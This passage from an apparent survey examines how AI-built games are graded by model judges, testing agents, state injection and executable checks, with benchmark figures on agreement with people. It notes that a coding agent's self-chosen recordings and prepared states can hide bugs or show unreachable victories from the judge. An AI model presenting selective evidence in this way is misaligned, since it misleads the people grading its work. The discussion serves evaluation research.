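Art affects more of the score than its 35% weight. In the example rubric, for a strategy game called *Skirmish*, the mechanics item for selecting and moving units gives at most half marks if the units are simple shapes, even if everything works. The items for content and readability have similar limits. A plain-looking game with faultless rules would therefore lose points in all four categories, and its mechanics score would understate how well its rules work.

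It helps to let the agent supply the inputs, because every game has its own controls and goals, and a judge that had to discover them might play badly and rate the game lower as a result. Fixed inputs also make it possible to record the same demonstration again.

The weakness is that the agent chooses what the judge sees. Suppose a platform game crashes when the player pauses and has a door on level two that never opens. If every recording shows a clean run through level one, no frame contains either fault and the judge has no reason to deduct points for them. The agent needn't be trying to hide anything, since it will naturally record what it has found to work. The hidden rubric encourages the agent to show as many features as possible, because those left out earn no points, but the agent isn't penalized for leaving out bugs.

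The benchmark also lets a recording start from a prepared state, such as a late battle or the moment before victory, because twenty seconds of play from the beginning would not reach the end of most games. But the agent writes the code that prepares these states, so a recording can show a victory screen that no player could reach from the title screen.

The judge can miss things even within a recording, as the video judge in *SWE-Game* did. When frames are half a second apart, a flash that lasts a tenth of a second has a one-in-five chance of appearing in one. The judge also receives no sound, so it grades rhythm games without the audio.

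Good games can also score zero if their recordings are missing. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored zero on five tasks, and in all five its build launched but it had submitted no input files. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often failed to submit them too, which helps explain its overall score of 2.15. These scores reflect how well the models followed the submission rules more than their ability to make games.

Luo and colleagues tested the judge's reliability by having it score the same evidence ten times, and reported standard deviations of at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or half a point out of 100. In a small comparison, the judge's scores differed from people's by more than that. On builds by Kimi-K2.6 from three kinds of game, people's scores averaged 22.69 and the judge's averaged 26.02. For idle games, in which progress continues largely by itself, the figures were 32.89 and 41.65. If the judge overscores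 every agent by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but the comparison covered only one agent. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were two points apart, so a small difference in how much the judge overscores them could reverse their order, even if its scores barely vary between runs.

### Where judges and people part ways

Li and colleagues used their rubrics to label 654 pairs of builds, about a third of them games or apps, and then asked models to predict whether each verdict was for the first build, the second build or a tie. The best judge, GPT-4.1, matched the experts on 70.34% of the pairs, compared with 84.56% for people doing the same task. Always choosing the second build would have been right 42% of the time.

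Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement rate was only 65.75% in *WebDevJudge*, compared with 90.95% in *ArtifactsBench*. The difference must come largely from the tests. *WebDevJudge* includes ties, and its judges see only the code and an opening screenshot. Its pairs may also be closer in quality. An agreement rate from one benchmark therefore gives little idea of how well the same judge will do on another. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

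Code was more useful evidence than screenshots in this test. When GPT-4.1 compared two builds from their screenshots alone, it agreed with the experts 60.55% of the time. With code alone it agreed 69.57% of the time, and adding the screenshots raised that by less than one percentage point. This is not surprising, because an opening screenshot shows almost nothing about how a page behaves.

Code that appears to implement a feature may not work, which can mislead a model that only reads the code. Li and colleagues tested this with 502 questions about whether a page could perform a particular task. From the code alone, GPT-4.1 recognised 90.0% of the tasks that the pages could perform, but 28% of the tasks it approved were impossible. A testing agent that operated the pages was wrong in only 18% of its approvals, but it recognised just 70.3% of the possible tasks because it sometimes made mistakes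 in operating the pages. Each method answered 75.1% of the questions correctly.

Model judges can also take a specification too literally. One page was supposed to have a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", but the row was labelled "Presentation". The instructions allowed different wording and the human experts accepted the page, while the judge and the testing agent both rejected it. The experts seem right under those instructions, though a client who cared about the label might also reject the page.

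The order of the two builds also affects the verdict. When Li and colleagues swapped the builds and asked again, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict for 83.3% of the pairs. In most of the other cases it favoured whichever build came second, despite instructions to ignore order. The reversals were no more common among ties than among clear wins, so close calls don't explain them. An evaluator can run every comparison in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, which takes twice as many model calls.

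Wu and colleagues tested whether automatic judges do worse on usability than on function. To judge function, a testing agent ran the written checks on each website. To judge usability, a model with no knowledge of the site explored it and set itself tasks, and a second model compared the records of two such visits. The automatic verdicts matched people's 80.2% of the time on function and 69.3% on usability.

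That gap looks like clear evidence that experience is harder to judge, but part of it comes from chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.589 for the checks and 0.563 for usability, so the judge was only slightly worse at usability after correcting for chance. Solving for *p*ₑ gives about 52% for the checks and 30% for usability. Agreement by chance was much more likely on the checks, probably because they had fewer possible verdicts.

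Wu and colleagues also found that sites built by weaker models were hard to use mostly because of broken features, while those built by stronger models mostly had design flaws such as awkward navigation. If that holds generally, a judge's agreement rate on last year's builds will overstate how well it grades this year's, because the remaining faults are subtler.

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, looked for the causes of such disagreements. They asked 13 model judges to choose between pairs of code completions, edits and chat answers for which a developer had already picked a favourite. They then described how the answers differed using a list of criteria, and fitted a statistical model to estimate how much weight people and judges gave each one. The weights differed significantly on eight criteria. In chat, for example, judges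 preferred longer explanations, while people preferred shorter ones. In code completion, judges gave more weight than developers did to functional correctness and less to clarity.

The best judges in the three settings agreed with developers between 6 and 18 percentage points more often than chance. Those figures exclude every pair on which the judge's choice changed when the order of the options changed. For completions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.14% on the pairs where it was consistent and 55.60% on all pairs. In a sample of 30 edits, the majority of a group of human annotators also chose the developer's favourite only 66.7% of the time.

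The judges in this test read code without seeing it run, so the results may not carry over to games. They are most relevant to judges like the one in *ArtifactsBench*, which reads the model's whole answer along with screenshots. Longer answers tended to score higher in that benchmark. The Tencent team suggests that deeper planning makes answers both longer and better, but a judge biased toward longer answers would produce the same pattern.

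### Training a judge on players' scores

One remedy for a judge model that scores games differently from players is to train it on players' scores. Of the 12 benchmarks compared in *AAAWorld*, including *ArtifactsBench* and V-GameGym, a set of tasks for the Python library Pygame, only *AAAWorld* itself does this. The team grouped its builds by the commercial game that each one imitated, then split the 255 groups into 205 for training, 25 for development and 25 for the final test, so no test game appeared in the training data. The judge was trained to predict the median of each build's human scores, after a correction for lenient and harsh raters.

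The team trained two reviewer models. One has 35 billion parameters and scores a build from 16 frames of a person's play. In a session of typical length, evenly spaced frames would be more than four seconds apart. The other has 9 billion parameters and must play the game itself, then score it based on that play. The team trained it with group relative policy optimisation, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and learns from those that score above the group's average.

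In the test results below, the mean error is the average distance from the human score on a scale of 0 to 100. A clear pair is two builds for the same task whose human scores differ by more than chance would explain.

| Reviewer | What it scored | Mean error | Rank correlation with people | Clear pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | A person's play | 30.47 | 0.380 | 77.2% |
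| GPT-6 Astra, untrained | A person's play | 24.82 | 0.381 | 76.3% |
| 35B reviewer, trained | A person's play | 7.45 | 0.383 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | Its own play | 34.62 | 0.268 | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | Its own play | 35.85 | 0.218 | 54.0% |
| 9B reviewer, trained | Its own play | 7.85 | 0.322 | 69.8% |

On people's recordings, training cut the error by three quarters but left the ordering almost unchanged. A small example shows how both can happen. If people give four builds 30, 38, 42 and 50, and an untrained judge gives them 70, 60, 80 and 76, the judge's mean error is 31.5. Halving each of the judge's scores and adding 4 gives 39, 34, 44 and 42, which reduces the mean error to 5.75. The judge still puts the first build above the second and the third above the fourth, so the rank correlation stays at 0.6.

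The judge in this example has learned that most builds deserve a score near 40, but nothing about which builds are better. A judge that gave every build a 40 might also have a small mean error, if human scores are bunched closely enough, but it couldn't rank the builds.

During development, the trained reviewer had a rank correlation of 0.401, compared with 0.291 for the untrained model, but the trained reviewer's advantage disappeared on the test games. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the low correlation of 0.38, because with a reliability of 0.727, a perfect judge would still correlate with the ratings at about √0.727, or 0.85. The reviewer is useful for estimating what score players would give a build, but the untrained model did just as well at choosing the better of two builds from a recording.

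Training seems to have helped more when the reviewer had to play the games itself. The 9-billion-parameter model improved on both measures of ordering, and its accuracy on clear pairs rose from 61.4% to 69.8%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test had only 162 clear pairs, from 116 builds. The team did not test GPT-6 Astra this way because of the cost. Who played made a large difference to the untrained 35-billion-parameter model, which ordered 77.2% of clear pairs correctly when it watched a person play, but only 54.0%, little better than chance, when it had to play.

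## Agents that operate the software and report whether it works

The 9-billion-parameter reviewer in *AAAWorld* played each build itself, but it only had to produce a score. A testing agent must report which requirements the build meets and support each verdict with something that happened while it used the software. It can find faults that a coding agent's own recordings would leave out, but it can also play badly and mistake the effects for faults in the build.

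### From a specification to a verdict

*WebGameBench* has 111 browser games, each with a fixed specification that both the coding agent and the testing agent work from. The specification sets out the goal, the controls, the rules, the feedback players should see, and how the game ends and restarts. Each specification has an average of 36 separately observable points, such as "Pressing the left arrow moves the player left".

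The coding agent gets one attempt. The benchmark's software puts the finished game at a web address, and the testing agent opens it in Chrome using Playwright, a library that lets programs control a browser. For the main results, the testing agent was Codex running GPT-5.4, with up to two hours per game and no fixed limit on the number of actions. Its instructions set this order of work:

1. Open the page and make a few moves to find out whether the game loads and starts.
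2. Turn the specification into a list of checks.
3. Try each check with ordinary clicks and key presses before turning to the source code or logs.
4. Record the state before the action, the action itself, what appeared on the screen, and any change in the score or other numbers.
5. Mark each requirement as passed, failed or unverified.

The agent may use source code to explain a failure, but not to prove that a feature works. On a board or grid, a click counts as working only if its effect appears where the player clicked.

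In a card game like UNO, for example, the agent clicked the draw pile and found that a decorative layer blocked the click. It also found that the game accepted illegal cards and didn't end the round as soon as the player's hand was empty. A screenshot probably wouldn't have revealed these bugs.

The agent then labels the whole game excellent, usable or unusable. An excellent game meets its main requirements completely and stably. A usable game has a playable main path but has faults outside the core. A game is unusable if players can't open it or can't complete its core loop.

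The May 2026 rates given earlier, 76.9% usable and 20.2% excellent, are for Claude Opus 4.7. They are based on the 104 of its 111 games that received a valid label. The other seven have no label because of problems such as infrastructure failures and evaluator timeouts. Across all 14 configurations, about 75% of the games in the two easiest difficulty levels were usable, compared with 12.6% in the hardest.

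### Two labels or three

Five people reviewed 43 builds, two per build, and the agent graded the same builds at three levels of reasoning effort. When excellent and usable counted as one label, the agent agreed with people on 66.7% of the builds at medium effort, 82.1% at high effort and 85.0% at the highest setting, which the main results use. Reports of a usable rate therefore need to include the evaluator's settings as well as its model. With three separate labels, agreement at the highest setting was only 50.0%.

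These last two percentages fit a comparison of 40 builds in which the agent and people agreed on 34 with two labels and on 20 with three. With so few builds, the 95% interval around 85.0% runs from about 71% to 93%. Most of the disagreement on three labels came from 12 builds that people had called excellent and the agent labeled usable.

The people and the agent may have applied different standards. People checked whether they could start the game, play it, see the score change and reach a proper ending, while the agent checked the game against its specification. In a farm management game, for instance, the agent noticed that a technology event didn't match the specification, which someone enjoying the game could easily miss. The 20.2% therefore probably underestimates the share of games that players would call excellent, though it may be a fair estimate of the share that meet the whole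 specification.

### Missing, or never reached?

If a specification calls for a shop after the first level and the testing agent never sees one, the coding agent may have left it out, or the testing agent may have failed to finish the level. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes this confusion as a major weakness of benchmarks that send an agent through a checklist. *GUITestScape* (2026), which tested 13 systems, found that agents also sometimes mistook a real fault in the software for their own error and didn't report it.

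The "unverified" mark in *WebGameBench* separates the two cases in the report, but someone still has to check whether the shop exists.

In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in software to see where testing agents miss them. They drew 26 fault patterns from 3,595 real bug fixes, then had a model write similar faults into 20 web applications. They kept a fault only if people could confirm it and the same steps produced its symptom in the altered copy but not in the clean one, which left 95 faults. The agents received a running application and a general instruction to look for defects, and could take up to 300 actions.

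The strongest agent in November 2026 was Claude Code with Opus 5.5. The rates that Wang and colleagues report work out as follows:

| What happened to the fault | Number of faults |
|---|---|
| Its location never appeared on the agent's screen | 5 |
| The agent saw the location but never triggered the fault | 11 |
| The agent triggered the fault but didn't report it | 10 |
| The agent reported it | 69 |

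Only five of the 26 missed faults were in places the agent never reached. One application had a Create button that turned grey whenever there was text in the search box, and the weaker agents never tried to use the two together. Another application, a Roman numeral converter, turned 421 into CDXX, which is 420. An agent tested 421 and recorded that the converter "works normally".

Raising the limit from 300 actions to 500 added only 3.2 percentage points to the strongest agent's score. The harness made a much larger difference. Opus 5.5 reported 72.6% of the faults when it ran in Claude Code and 42.1% in a simple harness, mainly because it recognised more of the faults it had triggered when it ran in Claude Code.

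These agents had a harder job than the one in *WebGameBench* because they had no specification describing what should happen. A specification would help with the Roman numerals but less with the Create button, since few specifications state that a search shouldn't disable an unrelated control.

### Using the code as a map

Liu and colleagues help the testing agent find what it hasn't tried by measuring which parts of the program have run. Their benchmark has 369 requests that people typed into an internal copy of Code Arena. Before testing a build, a tool attaches a counter to every JavaScript statement, and the software calculates

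coverage = statements that have run at least once / all statements

If a game has 1,000 statements and the agent's actions have run 820 of them, coverage is 82%. When three actions in a row run no new statements, the testing software passes the unused code to a second model, which writes a hint in plain English. If the unused code opens a shop, the hint might be to finish the first level and look for a shop. The testing agent never receives the code or the scoring criteria. It stops when it considers the testing complete or after 100 steps.

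Coverage helps explain the missing shop. If all the code has run and no shop has appeared, the coding agent probably left it out or got it wrong. If the code for a shop exists but hasn't run, the testing agent may have failed to reach it, or the game may offer no way in, and coverage alone can't show which. When Liu and colleagues looked at builds with less than 70% coverage, they typically found faults that would have stopped a person as well as the agent, such as an entry page that immediately showed an error.

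The hints had a modest effect on 360 builds by Claude Opus 5. The median share of functions that ran rose from 91.9% to 94.3%, and the number of builds below 90% fell from 139 to 99. Most of the builds were simple enough for an agent to explore without help. Coverage also doesn't measure correctness. The faulty line in a Roman numeral converter counts as covered once it runs, even though it returns the wrong answer.

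Scoring begins after the exploration ends. Model judges grade the build's appearance from screenshots and its usability from the record of actions. An agent then searches the record for evidence on each of the task's criteria (the benchmark has 5,088 in total). The testing agent doesn't see the criteria, so it can notice problems that nobody listed, but it may also skip something needed to judge a criterion.

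Liu and colleagues compared these scores with people's preferences in 197 sessions from the internal arena, where a person had chosen between two builds for the same request. The person had chosen the higher-scoring build in 168 sessions, or 85.3%. Agreement depended heavily on the gap between the two scores. The table gives this gap in standardised units, meaning that each part of the score is divided by its standard deviation across the builds before the parts are averaged.

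| Gap between the two scores | Sessions | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 | 65 | 73.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 86.7% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0% |

The score is thus much better at identifying a clear winner than at separating close competitors. The 85.3% agreement with people may also be somewhat inflated, because six annotators had reviewed the votes and corrected those they considered careless. That figure is for the whole system, and Liu and colleagues measured the hints' effect on coverage, which doesn't show how much the hints contributed to the agreement.

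The only disagreement among the 50 widest gaps was over two Sudoku games. One looked polished but crashed when the player entered the main game, and the other looked sparse but worked. The person chose the polished one, but the vote doesn't show whether they had seen the crash.

Claude Opus 4.8 both explored the software and scored it, and was also one of the 17 models in the ranking. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, 130 of the 136 pairs of models kept their order, and Opus 4.8 dropped only from sixth place to seventh. This is good evidence against strong favouritism in the scoring. But Gemini judged the records of Opus 4.8's exploration, so the test can't show whether a different agent exploring the software would have found different faults.

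### Setting the game to the required state

A hint can send the agent to fight a boss, but the agent still has to survive long enough to see what the boss does. Jia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *GameGen-Verifier*, skip the journey by changing the game's variables while it runs, a technique known as state injection. They write each requirement as a triple

(*P*, **a**, *Q*)

*P* is the precondition, the state in which the test starts. **a** is a short sequence of actions, and *Q* is the expected result. The form comes from Hoare logic, a 1969 method for reasoning about what programs do.

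Take a game whose specification says that a boss enters its second phase at half health and then fires three shots at a time. The test for the shots might be:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| *P* | The boss is in its second phase, and the player is in the arena with full health |
| **a** | Wait for the boss to attack once |
| *Q* | Three shots leave the boss |

An agent reads the source code to find which variables hold these facts. In an example by Jia and colleagues, the code puts a dragon at position (500, 300) and the player at (480, 350), and sets the player's health to 100 and a variable called bossPhase to 2. The verifier starts a fresh copy of the game, makes these changes, carries out the actions and collects screenshots and logs. A vision-language model then decides whether the evidence matches *Q*. If *Q* can be written as a condition on the game's state, a program can also check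 it.

This test doesn't establish that the boss ever enters its second phase. Another triple could check that by starting the boss just above half health and having the player hit it once; the phase should then change. If one test passes and the other fails, the developer knows which part to repair.

Jia and colleagues tried the method on 100 games that Claude Code had written with Opus 4.6. Three experts played each game and marked the requirements it failed, settling disagreements by majority vote. The verifier's best configuration agreed with the experts on 92.2% of the requirements. An agent that tested the games through ordinary play agreed on 58.8%, even though a second program kept sending it back to requirements it had skipped. Without the second program, the playing agent stopped after a few easy requirements and scored 1.1%. Injection was also about 17 times faster than play with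 the second program (443 seconds compared with 7,356), because the short tests can run in parallel.

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the 92.2% figure measures agreement on individual checks, not the share of games that were fully correct.

The comparison with open-ended play is also complicated by how the two methods treat untested requirements. The playing agent could mark a requirement as unverified, which always counted as a disagreement with the experts, while the verifier passed anything its tests hadn't contradicted. When the playing agent passed a requirement, the experts agreed 96.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the verifier. The playing agent's low score came largely from failing to confirm that working features worked.

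Because most requirements were met, a grader that passed everything by default, without opening the games, would have agreed with the experts about 81% of the time. This estimate comes from the published figures. The verifier passed every requirement that the experts passed, so its only errors were faults it missed. These made up 7.8% of all requirements and 8.8% of the verifier's passes, so the verifier passed about 89% of the requirements (0.078/0.088) and the experts passed about 81%.

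By the same arithmetic, the experts marked about 19% of the requirements as failed, and the verifier missed roughly two in five of those failures. These are rough estimates, because the figures for the playing agent imply a slightly lower share of passes. The experts may have missed some faults too, since they had to reach each feature by playing, and a requirement that none of them marked as failed counted as a pass.

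### What injection leaves out

Like the prepared recordings in *GameCraft-Bench*, injection skips the progress a player would need to make, a weakness the survey also notes. The test of the boss's second phase can pass even if the door to the arena never opens.

The agent in *WebGameBench* met a similar problem in a gold-mining game. It set up a cleared level to inspect the shop that should follow. It also found that a player who reached the target score still lost when the countdown ended, which a test that began at the shop would have missed.

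Injection can also create a state that the game would never produce, such as bossPhase set to 2 while the boss still has full health. A build that calculates the phase from the boss's health on every update would immediately reset it to 1, and the test for three shots would fail although the game was correct. Jia and colleagues count a test as failed if the verifier can't establish the required state after several tries, so a problem with the testing can again be held against the build.

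*WebGameBench* has stricter rules for its own prepared states. The agent must confirm that the state has taken effect, then perform the final action with real clicks or keys. If it can't set up the state, the requirement doesn't automatically count as failed. In a *Tetris*-like game, the agent prepared one board that was a move away from clearing four lines and another with the score just below what the next level required. The lines cleared properly, but the level didn't advance at the target score.

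*GameASG-Bench* requires the coding agent to provide a function that loads named situations. Ordinary play must be able to reach each situation, and loading one must not produce the outcome under test. A situation close to victory, for example, must still require the player to win. The coding agent therefore writes part of the test setup, and that code can introduce faults of its own. In *Turbo Smash Beast*, written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, loading a situation stopped the game's clock and the car no longer responded to the controls, although it had driven normally on a freshly loaded page.

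Limited access to the source code can also make testing harder. Browser games are convenient to test because a test can often read and change their variables directly. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) describes a 3D game in which the testing agent added a small helper to the code, then used it to choose the wave of enemies, move the player and damage the boss. A tester who has only the URL of a finished game may have to play through it to reach the same situations.

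Games made with engines such as Unity, Godot and Unreal are harder to test. Peng, Tao and colleagues (2026) explain in *StatePortal* that an outside program can detect little more of a finished game than a running process and a picture. They surveyed 47 open-source games made with these engines and found no test that drove a game to a state that requires play to reach. In their system, an agent reads each application's source code and writes an interface that tests can use to load a state.

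Peng and colleagues used that interface to separate the difficulty of reaching a state from the difficulty of acting in it. They set 61 tasks in ten applications, seven of them games, and pooled the results for three models. An agent that saw the screen and used the mouse and keyboard completed none of the tasks from the opening screen. The completion rate rose to 10.4% when the system first tried to load the required state, and to 27.5% when the system also sent the final action through the interface.

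A shortcut to the right state helps, but it is difficult to build. The loaded state was correct in only about 37% of the trials with the mouse and keyboard, and even when it was correct, the agent often failed to carry out the action. Sending the action through code avoids those failures, but it usually bypasses the buttons too, so a broken button would go unnoticed.

The screen can also be wrong when the software's variables are right. Peng and colleagues therefore accept a result only if it passes both a program that reads the state and a vision model that checks the screen. Their vision model rejected 77 of 80 images with faults that the program couldn't detect. But those faults were blank screens and striped overlays, which are much easier to spot than a boss firing three shots instead of two. A program can count the shots exactly, and the vision model can then check whether the player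 can see them.

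## Programs that check the state of the running game

A program can count the shots a boss fires by comparing the game's list of every object in the arena before and after the attack. All executable checks apply a fixed condition to a game's state in this way. Only choosing the condition takes judgement, and a badly chosen one gives the same wrong answer every time.

### From a picture to a condition

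A game engine draws each frame from positions, sizes, angles and image files, so a program can check many visual requirements by reading the game's data. *GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang et al., 2026) uses this approach to grade 333 tasks for the Godot engine without showing any judge a picture.

One of their tasks calls for a 3D scene in which a camera with a 70.9° field of view shows five green spheres near some water. A person would look at the screen. A program can instead work out where each sphere lies relative to the camera: *d* metres in front of it, *u* metres above or below the centre line, and *r* metres to one side. If 70.9° is the vertical angle and *a* is the screen's width divided by its height, the centre of the sphere is in view when

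*d* > 0, |*u*| ≤ *d* × tan 35.45°, and |*r*| ≤ *a* × *d* × tan 35.45°

The tangent is about 0.71, so a sphere five metres ahead can be up to 3.6 metres above or below the centre line.

Contact is simpler to check. In another task, each unit in a strategy game has a circular body of radius 14 and a detection circle of radius 35, so one unit detects another when their centres are at most 14 + 35 = 49 apart. A task about a crusader needs sixteen animations, named *idle0* to *idle7* and *run0* to *run7*, and a program can read which one is active and which frame it has reached.

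The rules of a game can also be turned into checks on its state. In an example from *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark of very long browser-game projects, a turret protects a base called the Nexus. If the Nexus is attacked while the turret stands, the Nexus's health must not change.

| Requirement | Condition on the state | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The camera shows the sphere | The sphere's centre lies within the field of view | Another object hides it |
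| A unit notices its neighbour | Their centres are at most 49 apart | The unit notices but does nothing |
| The crusader is running | A *run* animation is active and its frame number advances | The images under that name show something else |
| The turret protects the Nexus | The Nexus loses no health while the turret stands | The player can't tell why the attack failed |

The fault in the animation row is common. Agents in *GameDevBench* often chose the wrong images, such as walking poses for an attack. A test that checks only the animation's name would accept them, so a stricter test must also compare the images with those in a reference solution. The person writing the test still has to decide which images show running, but only once.

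### A test for a spike

Suppose a platform game's specification requires spikes to hurt the player. A game advances in ticks, each of which is one update of its simulation. The test below covers 120 ticks, or two seconds of play at 60 ticks per second.

```
load the level
place the player just left of a spike
contact = no
hold the "right" key

repeat 120 times:
    health_before = player.health
    advance the game by one tick
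    if contact = no and the player touched the spike:
        contact = yes
        health_at_contact = health_before
    if contact = yes:
        if player.health < health_at_contact
           or the player has respawned:
            return PASS

if contact = no:
    return NOT TESTED
return FAIL
```

The game passes only if the player touches the spike and is then harmed. Comparing the player's health at the start and the end would be simpler, but a game with a harmless spike would then pass if an enemy hurt the player on the way to it.

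A test for whether the player touched a spike should record contacts as they happen. Some games send the player back to the start in the same tick as the contact, so the player and the spike no longer overlap when the tick ends.

The test can still pass when the spike does nothing. If hunger slowly drains the player's health, the health will fall after the contact anyway. Running the same test without holding the key reveals this, because the health will fall in that run too.

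If the player never reaches the spike, perhaps because of a wall, the result is NOT TESTED, like the "unverified" mark in *WebGameBench*. *3D GameDev Arena* similarly instructs testers to mark such a case as blocked and not to alter the game to suit the test. *GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of add-ons for released games, records a test as unobserved if a crash stops it from running. One crash then doesn't look like a dozen separate faults, though the submission still fails the task.

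### Tests made from tutorials

Chi and colleagues built their tasks from 57 YouTube tutorials and 31 written ones, each with a finished project that anyone could download. A coding agent divided the tutorials into tasks and wrote the instructions, an unfinished starting project and the tests. The tests had to fail on the starting project and pass on the finished one.

People then reviewed 41 of the generated tasks in a pilot. They found no issues in 43%, minor issues in 50% and major ones in 7%. Minor issues included scenes outside the camera's view and tests for things that the instructions never requested. In one ambiguous test, the instruction was to format some text about a quest, but the test accepted only "Destroy 5 ships 00/05", so an agent that wrote "0/5" would fail. Running such a test on both projects doesn't reveal the problem, because the finished project contains exactly the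 expected text and passes.

More than half of the pilot tasks thus needed correction, even though their tests were deterministic. Chi and colleagues had an agent use a checklist to fix the most common mistakes, and eight people then reviewed every task. The final benchmark has 154 tasks and 179 variants, such as a request for the running animation instead of the walking one.

The table below gives average results for eight models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. All eight models could take screenshots of the editor and record video of the game.

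| Skill | Share of tasks | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Gameplay logic | 19.8% | 51.4% |
| 3D graphics and animation | 26.7% | 38.4% |
| 2D graphics and animation | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| User interface | 20.1% | 32.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, with 53.8%, but by September 2026 *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 70.6%, plus or minus 4.9 points. The gaps between skills may also have changed.

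The differences between skills show that a test without pictures can still measure how well an agent understands pictures. GPT-5.4 solved 52.0% of the tasks with the screenshots and video, and 41.1% without them.

Some of the failures are weaker evidence about the quality of the game. Godot builds a game from parts called nodes, and a missing or wrongly attached node appeared in 63.4% of the failures by the four best configurations. Such an error often means a broken feature, but a task about menus also requires the button nodes to have exact names that players never see. An agent that used other names would have disobeyed the instructions without making the menu any worse to use.

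Chi and colleagues describe their tasks as relatively simple by design, and most involve adding one feature to an existing project. Results on larger engines have been lower. *GameEngineBench* (2026) sets tasks in Unreal Engine and grades them with hidden tests. Claude Fable 5 led in July 2026 with 46.4% (95% interval 37.3% to 55.5%), but paired tests found no significant difference between it and the next three configurations.

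### Checking games that share no code

When an agent only has to finish an existing project, the test writers already know how the project is laid out. For games written from scratch, *SWE-Game* relies on instrumentation, which consists of the labels described earlier and extra code that lets outside software observe the game. Its 247 tasks come from 41 finished Godot games, which also serve as references for correct behaviour.

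A construction task works like this:

1. The agent puts its objects into groups with standard names, such as gb_player, gb_hazard and gb_door. It also states which of its variables hold the health, score, timer and progress, and lists its levels and endings in a file.
2. The benchmark's software validates these declarations and adds its own code to a copy of the game. That code records positions, contacts and changes of state.
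3. The software places the player, sends inputs and compares what happens with the requirements.
4. For longer stretches of play, it runs the game again for the same length of time with no input.

The agent labels the game's variables, and the benchmark defines the checks and the expected results. In the reference version of *Beacon Relay*, a 3D platform game, touching a hazard removes one of three shields, while another game might subtract 20 points from a health bar. The same test can cover both because it reads whichever variable the agent has declared as health.

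The no-input run detects games that finish by themselves. A moving platform might carry an idle player to the goal, or a faulty timer might trigger a win after ten seconds. If the no-input run reaches the goal, the run with input gets no credit. But this control only shows that some input was necessary, so a game that triggered a win whenever the player pressed any key would still pass.

Some of the inputs come from the agent, which submits short demonstrations of its own game's features. Each demonstration starts from a fresh launch, and an outcome counts only if it doesn't also occur when the game runs without input. Chen and colleagues also recorded input sequences that work in the reference game, and they replay these in the agent's game with the original timing.

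Those reference inputs may not work when the agent has designed its own levels. The short brief for *Beacon Relay* lets the agent choose the course layout and tune the movement. Running for one second and then jumping, as in a recording, may clear a gap in the reference game but send the player into a pit in an equally good alternative. To reduce this problem, the software starts some recordings from a position defined by a nearby object, such as a hazard.

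Mismatched inputs may still explain part of the low scores for mechanics, which include these replays. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 working from a brief scored 27.6 out of 100 for mechanics but 81.0 for playability, which relies on the agent's own demonstrations. With a full design document, it scored 33.0 for mechanics and 91.9 for playability. A design document sets the rules but can leave many distances unspecified, so it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of the gap comes from faults in the games and how much from recordings that don't fit them.

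### How often the verdicts are right

The 1,200 behaviours that people labelled for Chen and colleagues came from 100 games, none of which had served in building the checks. The programs accepted 411 of the 452 correct behaviours and caught 705 of the 748 defective ones, so

balanced accuracy = ½ × (411/452 + 705/748) = ½ × (90.93% + 94.25%) = 92.59%

The video judge accepted 81.41% of the correct behaviours and caught 75.40% of the defective ones, which gives about 78.41%.

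The share of passes that are wrong matters more to someone reading a report of passes and failures. The programs passed 454 behaviours, and 43 of those (9.5%) were defective. By the same calculation, the video judge passed about 552, and about 184 of those (33%) were defective.

These proportions depend on how common defects are, and more than 60% of the behaviours in this sample were defective. In a much better set of games, with 100 defects among 1,000 behaviours, programs with the same error rates would catch 94 of the defects but also fail about 82 correct behaviours. Nearly half of the reported failures would be false alarms. As agents improve, a failed check therefore becomes less trustworthy unless somebody improves the check too.

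### Why looks count for 15%

Chen and colleagues grade appearance with a vision-language model, which scores frames of gameplay against a rubric written for each game. The 41 rubrics have 658 items altogether. On 200 clips, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.829 with people's ratings and differed from them by an average of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated scores of the same clip had a standard deviation of 0.034.

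The correlation can't be compared directly with the 92.59%, because one measures the ordering of clips and the other measures yes-or-no verdicts. It does support using the model for looks. The same study found video a poor guide to behaviour, and the instructions to the visual judge acknowledge that footage can't establish exact input delay, unseen collisions or sound. Programs therefore decide whether the game works, and the model decides how well it presents itself. The results combine as

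*S* = 0.85*O* + 0.15*V*

where *O* is the score for everything outside the visual rubric and *V* is the visual score. When Opus 5 worked from briefs, its *O* was 47.1 and its *V* was 69.2, which gives 50.4.

The accuracy figures support this division of labour, but the weights are still a choice, and they affect the ranking. With the published weights, Grok 4.6 beats GPT-5.6 Luna on briefs by 39.0 to 34.2. Working back from the component scores gives Grok an *O* of 37.4 and a *V* of 48.4, and Luna 29.6 and 60.1. With equal weights, Luna would win by 44.8 to 42.9, and it would lead if looks counted for more than about 40% of the score.

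### Repairing a game without breaking it

Repair is easier to check than construction because the finished reference games already establish the correct behaviour. The repair track of *GameXpert-Bench* starts from 50 levels of unpublished browser games. People reviewed each one for more than 24 hours. A program then inserts 19 to 27 bugs into each level, most of them changes to one or two lines, and stores the edit that reverses each bug.

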